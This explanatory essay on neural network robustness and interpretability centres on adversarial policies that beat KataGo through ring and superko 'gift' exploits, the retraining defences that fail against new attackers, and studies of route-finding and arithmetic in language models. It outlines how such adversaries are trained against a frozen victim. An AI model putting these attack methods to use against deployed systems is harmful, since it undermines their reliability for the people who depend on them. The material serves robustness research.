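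KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search tries out continuations before each move. Search length is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent only to beat KataGo:

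1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. It begins with early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger versions, and then to longer searches, as it starts to win.

Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ends the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so an early pass can lose a game that looks won. After the researchers added a hand-written rule forbidding such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. This failure reveals little about how KataGo judges groups of stones.

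Repeating the attack against the corrected program produced a more interesting adversary. It coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It also beats the original program, without the added rule, at every search length the researchers tried:

| Visits per move | None | 4,096 | 1 million | 10 million |
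|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won by the adversary | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, KataGo would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but not enough to make the program safe.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo because KataGo badly misevaluates the ring. In most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent until late in the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Such confidence suggests a shortcut more than an imprecise version of the right procedure.

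Two other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. For comparison, someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

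KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", according to Scientific American. Both can be true of a program because ordinary games hardly ever contain the positions that defeat it. For the same reason, a network can have almost no loss and still fail.

### How a network might miscount liberties

Wu also proposed a mechanism in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. The network could find the liberties of a large group by passing counts from stone to stone. At each stone, it would add the adjacent liberties to the count arriving from the east and send the total west, and it would do the same in the other directions.

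This works for any group without a loop. In a hypothetical row of five stones with 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties next to them, the middle stone receives a count of 1 from each side and adds its own 2, which gives the correct total of 4.

In a ring, the counts keep circulating. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 6 liberties in all. After 20 layers, each stone has received a count of 6 from each direction, for a total of 12. After 40 layers, the total is 24. A group that is about to lose a race to capture would therefore look safe.

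To count correctly in a ring, the network must keep track of which stones it has already counted, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the simpler method would rarely fail and training would do little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, but a few layers can recognise them directly.

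The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but kept the enemy group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside. Wu manually tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, all independently trained, and they badly misjudged rings too.

These tests show that the ring triggers the error, but not that the network counts liberties twice. A network that had learned that large, well-connected groups survive might also misjudge rings. Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that convolution and scarce data together cause the failure, but stressed that he had no direct confirmation of the counting method.

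Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in much the same channels. A signal that has to travel around a long ring before it matters could produce such a late difference, but so could many other mechanisms. A stronger test would be to copy the activations of those channels from the broken-ring position into the complete-ring position and see whether the misjudgement disappears.

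Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's network, thought that a rough explanation of the attack would probably not be hard to find. But she reported that a group looking into a related problem with liberty counting had made little progress. Wu's proposal remains a plausible hypothesis, since nobody has reverse-engineered the network it describes.

### Retraining against the attack

If KataGo fails on rings because they are rare in its training, training it on more rings should help. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed greatly. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits.

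The defence worked only against that adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two further defences. For one defence, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose attention can directly connect distant points on the board.

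| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
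| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the sixth row used less than 5 percent of the defender's computation and succeeded at 512 visits, but won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The defender also learned to beat each attacker it trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits.

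People see only minor differences between the new rings and the old ones, such as their size or the shape of the group inside them, and find the new ones no harder to handle. If the program had learned to count liberties correctly in any ring, it should not have been so easy to beat with another variant. Retraining seems to have added responses to particular kinds of ring without replacing the faulty procedure.

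Wu offers a somewhat different explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the new defences. Rings occur in an enormous number of tactical situations. They can be large or small, contain a living or a dying group, and be in a race with other groups outside. Self-play explores such races thoroughly for ordinary groups, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well to rings. On this account, a retrained network might count a ring's liberties correctly but misjudge the fight around it, which would lead to the same kind of capture for a different reason.

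The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally take one back. A "superko" rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position, makes the recapture illegal, so KataGo loses the game. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule in its input. The same shape occurs in ordinary games and is almost always harmless, so the network probably learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

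Wu's test of the gift attack is more direct than the evidence about rings. The input specifies which rule applies, and the right answer depends on it, but the network's output doesn't change. This shows what the learned procedure leaves out, even if we don't know which neurons are responsible. The consequences of the omission appear within two or three moves, which helps explain why longer searches correct it more easily than they correct misjudged rings.

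### Convolution, self-play or rare data

A vision transformer was also vulnerable, although convolution had seemed a likely cause of the ring failures because every vulnerable program with a public design used it. The transformer learned only from its own games, so it can't have inherited the weakness from a convolutional program's play. With 32,768 visits, it played at roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78 percent of games to a new adversary with twice as many visits. Even the adversary trained against KataGo beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

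The failure therefore doesn't require convolution. But the result doesn't completely refute Wu's mechanism, because a transformer that can connect distant points might still learn to pass counts between neighbours. It also doesn't show whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play instead. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that makes rings, and may settle on a way of judging groups that neither copy can exploit. Training against a varied population of opponents might prevent this.

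Another experiment makes self-play look less decisive. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two smaller networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The networks then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained rings. The attack succeeded in 70.4 percent of games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against the mixed one.

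The convolutional network also failed, though it hadn't learned from self-play. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so scarce data better explains the failure all these programs share. The comparison is imperfect because these networks are weaker than KataGo and started from dangerous positions, so some of their losses may reflect ordinary weakness.

The mixed network's better result may also overstate what it learned. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would finally own the stones in the rings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If these are averages over the points in question, an output of 0 everywhere would have scored 1. The mixed network seems to have been confidently wrong less often, but its predictions were still unreliable. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new adversary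 against it, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had looked strong until they were tested against new attackers.

A test with ladders gives clearer evidence that the mixed network represents distant parts of the board better. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and stones far away can decide whether the chased group escapes. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict the result. The predictions were right 80.0 percent of the time with the mixed network and 59.2 percent with the convolutional one. Half the ladders ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent.

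### Directions without a consistent map

Finding a route through a city has a clearer intended algorithm than playing Go. A network should keep track of the current intersection and choose a street that exists and leads towards the destination. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers learn to do this from turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York.

Nearly every turn the networks produced was legal, but the turns did not fit together into one city. When the researchers reconstructed a street map consistent with the networks' routes, it contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others at impossible angles.

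They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their choices with other legal turns. For networks trained on efficient routes, replacing only 1 percent of the choices cut the share of valid trips from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random walks through the streets were much less affected. Efficient routes rarely include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so most of these failures probably occurred because the detours put the networks in situations unlike their training data.

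A program that tracked its position would have no difficulty with detours, because two routes that end at the same intersection leave the same streets available. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues found that the networks often treated such routes differently. This is stronger evidence against a consistent internal map than any single illegal turn, which could be an occasional error in a sound procedure. It doesn't show what the networks do instead. They might recognise stretches of common routes, or keep a map that is accurate along busy roads and vague elsewhere.

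### Sums from many partial rules

The small addition networks described earlier work column by column and handle carries by a method that researchers could write as a program. Larger language models seem to do short sums differently. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and several other models and found that they relied heavily on a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes answers that fit it more likely. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

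An invented example shows how such rules can combine. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers from 150 to 180, and another might favour answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. A third neuron that favours answers from 140 to 165 would leave only 158, the correct answer, even though no single neuron performs the subtraction.

Researchers at Anthropic similarly found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit. Combining the two gives the right answer, but few people would write this down as a method for addition.

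A single wrong answer may not distinguish these methods from ordinary column arithmetic. If the third neuron in the example responded too weakly, the model might answer 168. A pupil working out 226 − 68 would also get 168 after forgetting to subtract the first borrow from the tens column. A researcher would need many errors to tell the procedures apart. Mistakes that cluster around borrows would support the column method, while mistakes near the edges of the ranges that particular neurons respond to would support the partial rules.

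These findings concern short sums that a model answers in one step. Newer models are much better at mathematics, and they can write out intermediate steps or run a calculator. Partial rules that would fail on long sums may be good enough for each small step of a written calculation. We therefore can't infer from these findings how often current systems get sums wrong, although those systems may still use the same kind of rules within individual steps.

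### What narrow training leaves in and out

The differences between small adders and language models illustrate the main objection to clean tasks: a researcher can understand a small network completely, but the mechanism it uses may exist only because the task was narrow.

The letter-repeating transformers, for example, learned to suppress the most recent letters, which made them fail on blocks such as AABBCC. Their author suspects that suppression was worthwhile because the networks had four attention heads and only six letters to choose from in each block, so ruling out a few letters helped a lot. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and would gain little by ruling out three or four. The failure on AABBCC is a poor guide to how language models handle repetition.

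The same author points out that narrow training isn't limited to toy problems. Companies often adapt a general model to a narrow task such as writing code, and the model might develop specialised mechanisms as a result. If so, the tendencies of narrowly trained networks would matter in practice, but an explanation of the general model might not apply to the adapted one.

Adhikari (2025) argues in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* that narrow training may also make mechanisms simpler. In indirect object identification, a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small, a general language model, does this with several kinds of attention head working in sequence. Adhikari reduced each sentence to three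 names, and the network must answer with the name that appears only once. After "John, Mary, John", for example, it must answer "Mary".

A network with one attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 percent. With two heads in a single layer, it solved the task perfectly. One head's output is mainly the sum of the vectors for the two names, and the other's is mainly the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, these give

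(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right,

so the wrong name cancels out. The match is approximate, because the output of the second head also points partly in the direction of the sum.

Adhikari suggests that the circuits in general models may be more complicated than the task requires because those models have to do many things at once. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven. Six possible names give only 60 inputs, and every training batch contained all of them. A table of 60 answers would have scored just as well, and there were no unseen inputs on which the network could fail. The names also always appear in the same places. When Adhikari trained the network without information about position, it reached only about 70 percent accuracy.

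GPT-2 small has to find names anywhere in a sentence and detect when the next word shouldn't be a name. Some of its additional heads may be needed for this. The two-head network shows that two heads are enough for the reduced task, but it doesn't show that the rest of GPT-2's circuit is unnecessary.

Analyses of clean tasks can still predict failures in other networks. For example, the analysis of how a sparse network closes Python lists pointed to a mistake that ordinary dense networks also make. The sparse network was trained on real code, and only the task chosen for analysis was narrow. This seems a better compromise than training a network on 60 inputs, because the network still has to handle everything else in the code.

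### Full understanding or practical results

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this trade-off. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind called for a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. They had become less hopeful about completely reverse-engineering networks, and proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of real systems. They would use the simplest methods that work and check progress on measurable tasks. In the same month, Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, defended the "ambitious" goal of understanding how networks really work.

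In January 2026, ARC presented its small networks as a challenge for the ambitious side. ARC's own aim doesn't fully match either side's, because the explanations it wants need not make sense to people, and it hopes that even partial success would be useful in practice.

The Go programs support part of each position. Nobody needed to understand KataGo's weights to find the ring attack, to show that breaking the ring removes the error, or to teach the attack to a human player. Waiting for a complete explanation would probably have delayed all three. But practical methods have not produced a reliable repair. Nine rounds of attack and defence removed the failures each attacker had found but left others, and without an account of the mechanism nobody could tell in advance how many remained.

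A full explanation would not necessarily lead to a repair. Researchers might discover exactly how KataGo judges rings and find that a correct method requires a larger network or far more varied training, but they would at least know what to change. For example, the explanation of the tiny ten-weight network in *AlgZoo* leads directly to weights that make no errors.

Researchers could combine the approaches by testing Wu's hypothesis. They could train small networks only to count the liberties of groups, with large rings as rare as they are in ordinary games. A computer can calculate every right answer, and if the double-counting hypothesis is right, the networks should overcount the liberties of rings but not of the same groups with one stone removed. If they did, researchers could trace how the counts circulate and then look for the same pattern in KataGo, starting with the channels in layer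 26. If KataGo's activations showed no such pattern, the small networks would have learned a different mechanism, and researchers would have to explain the Go failures by studying KataGo itself.
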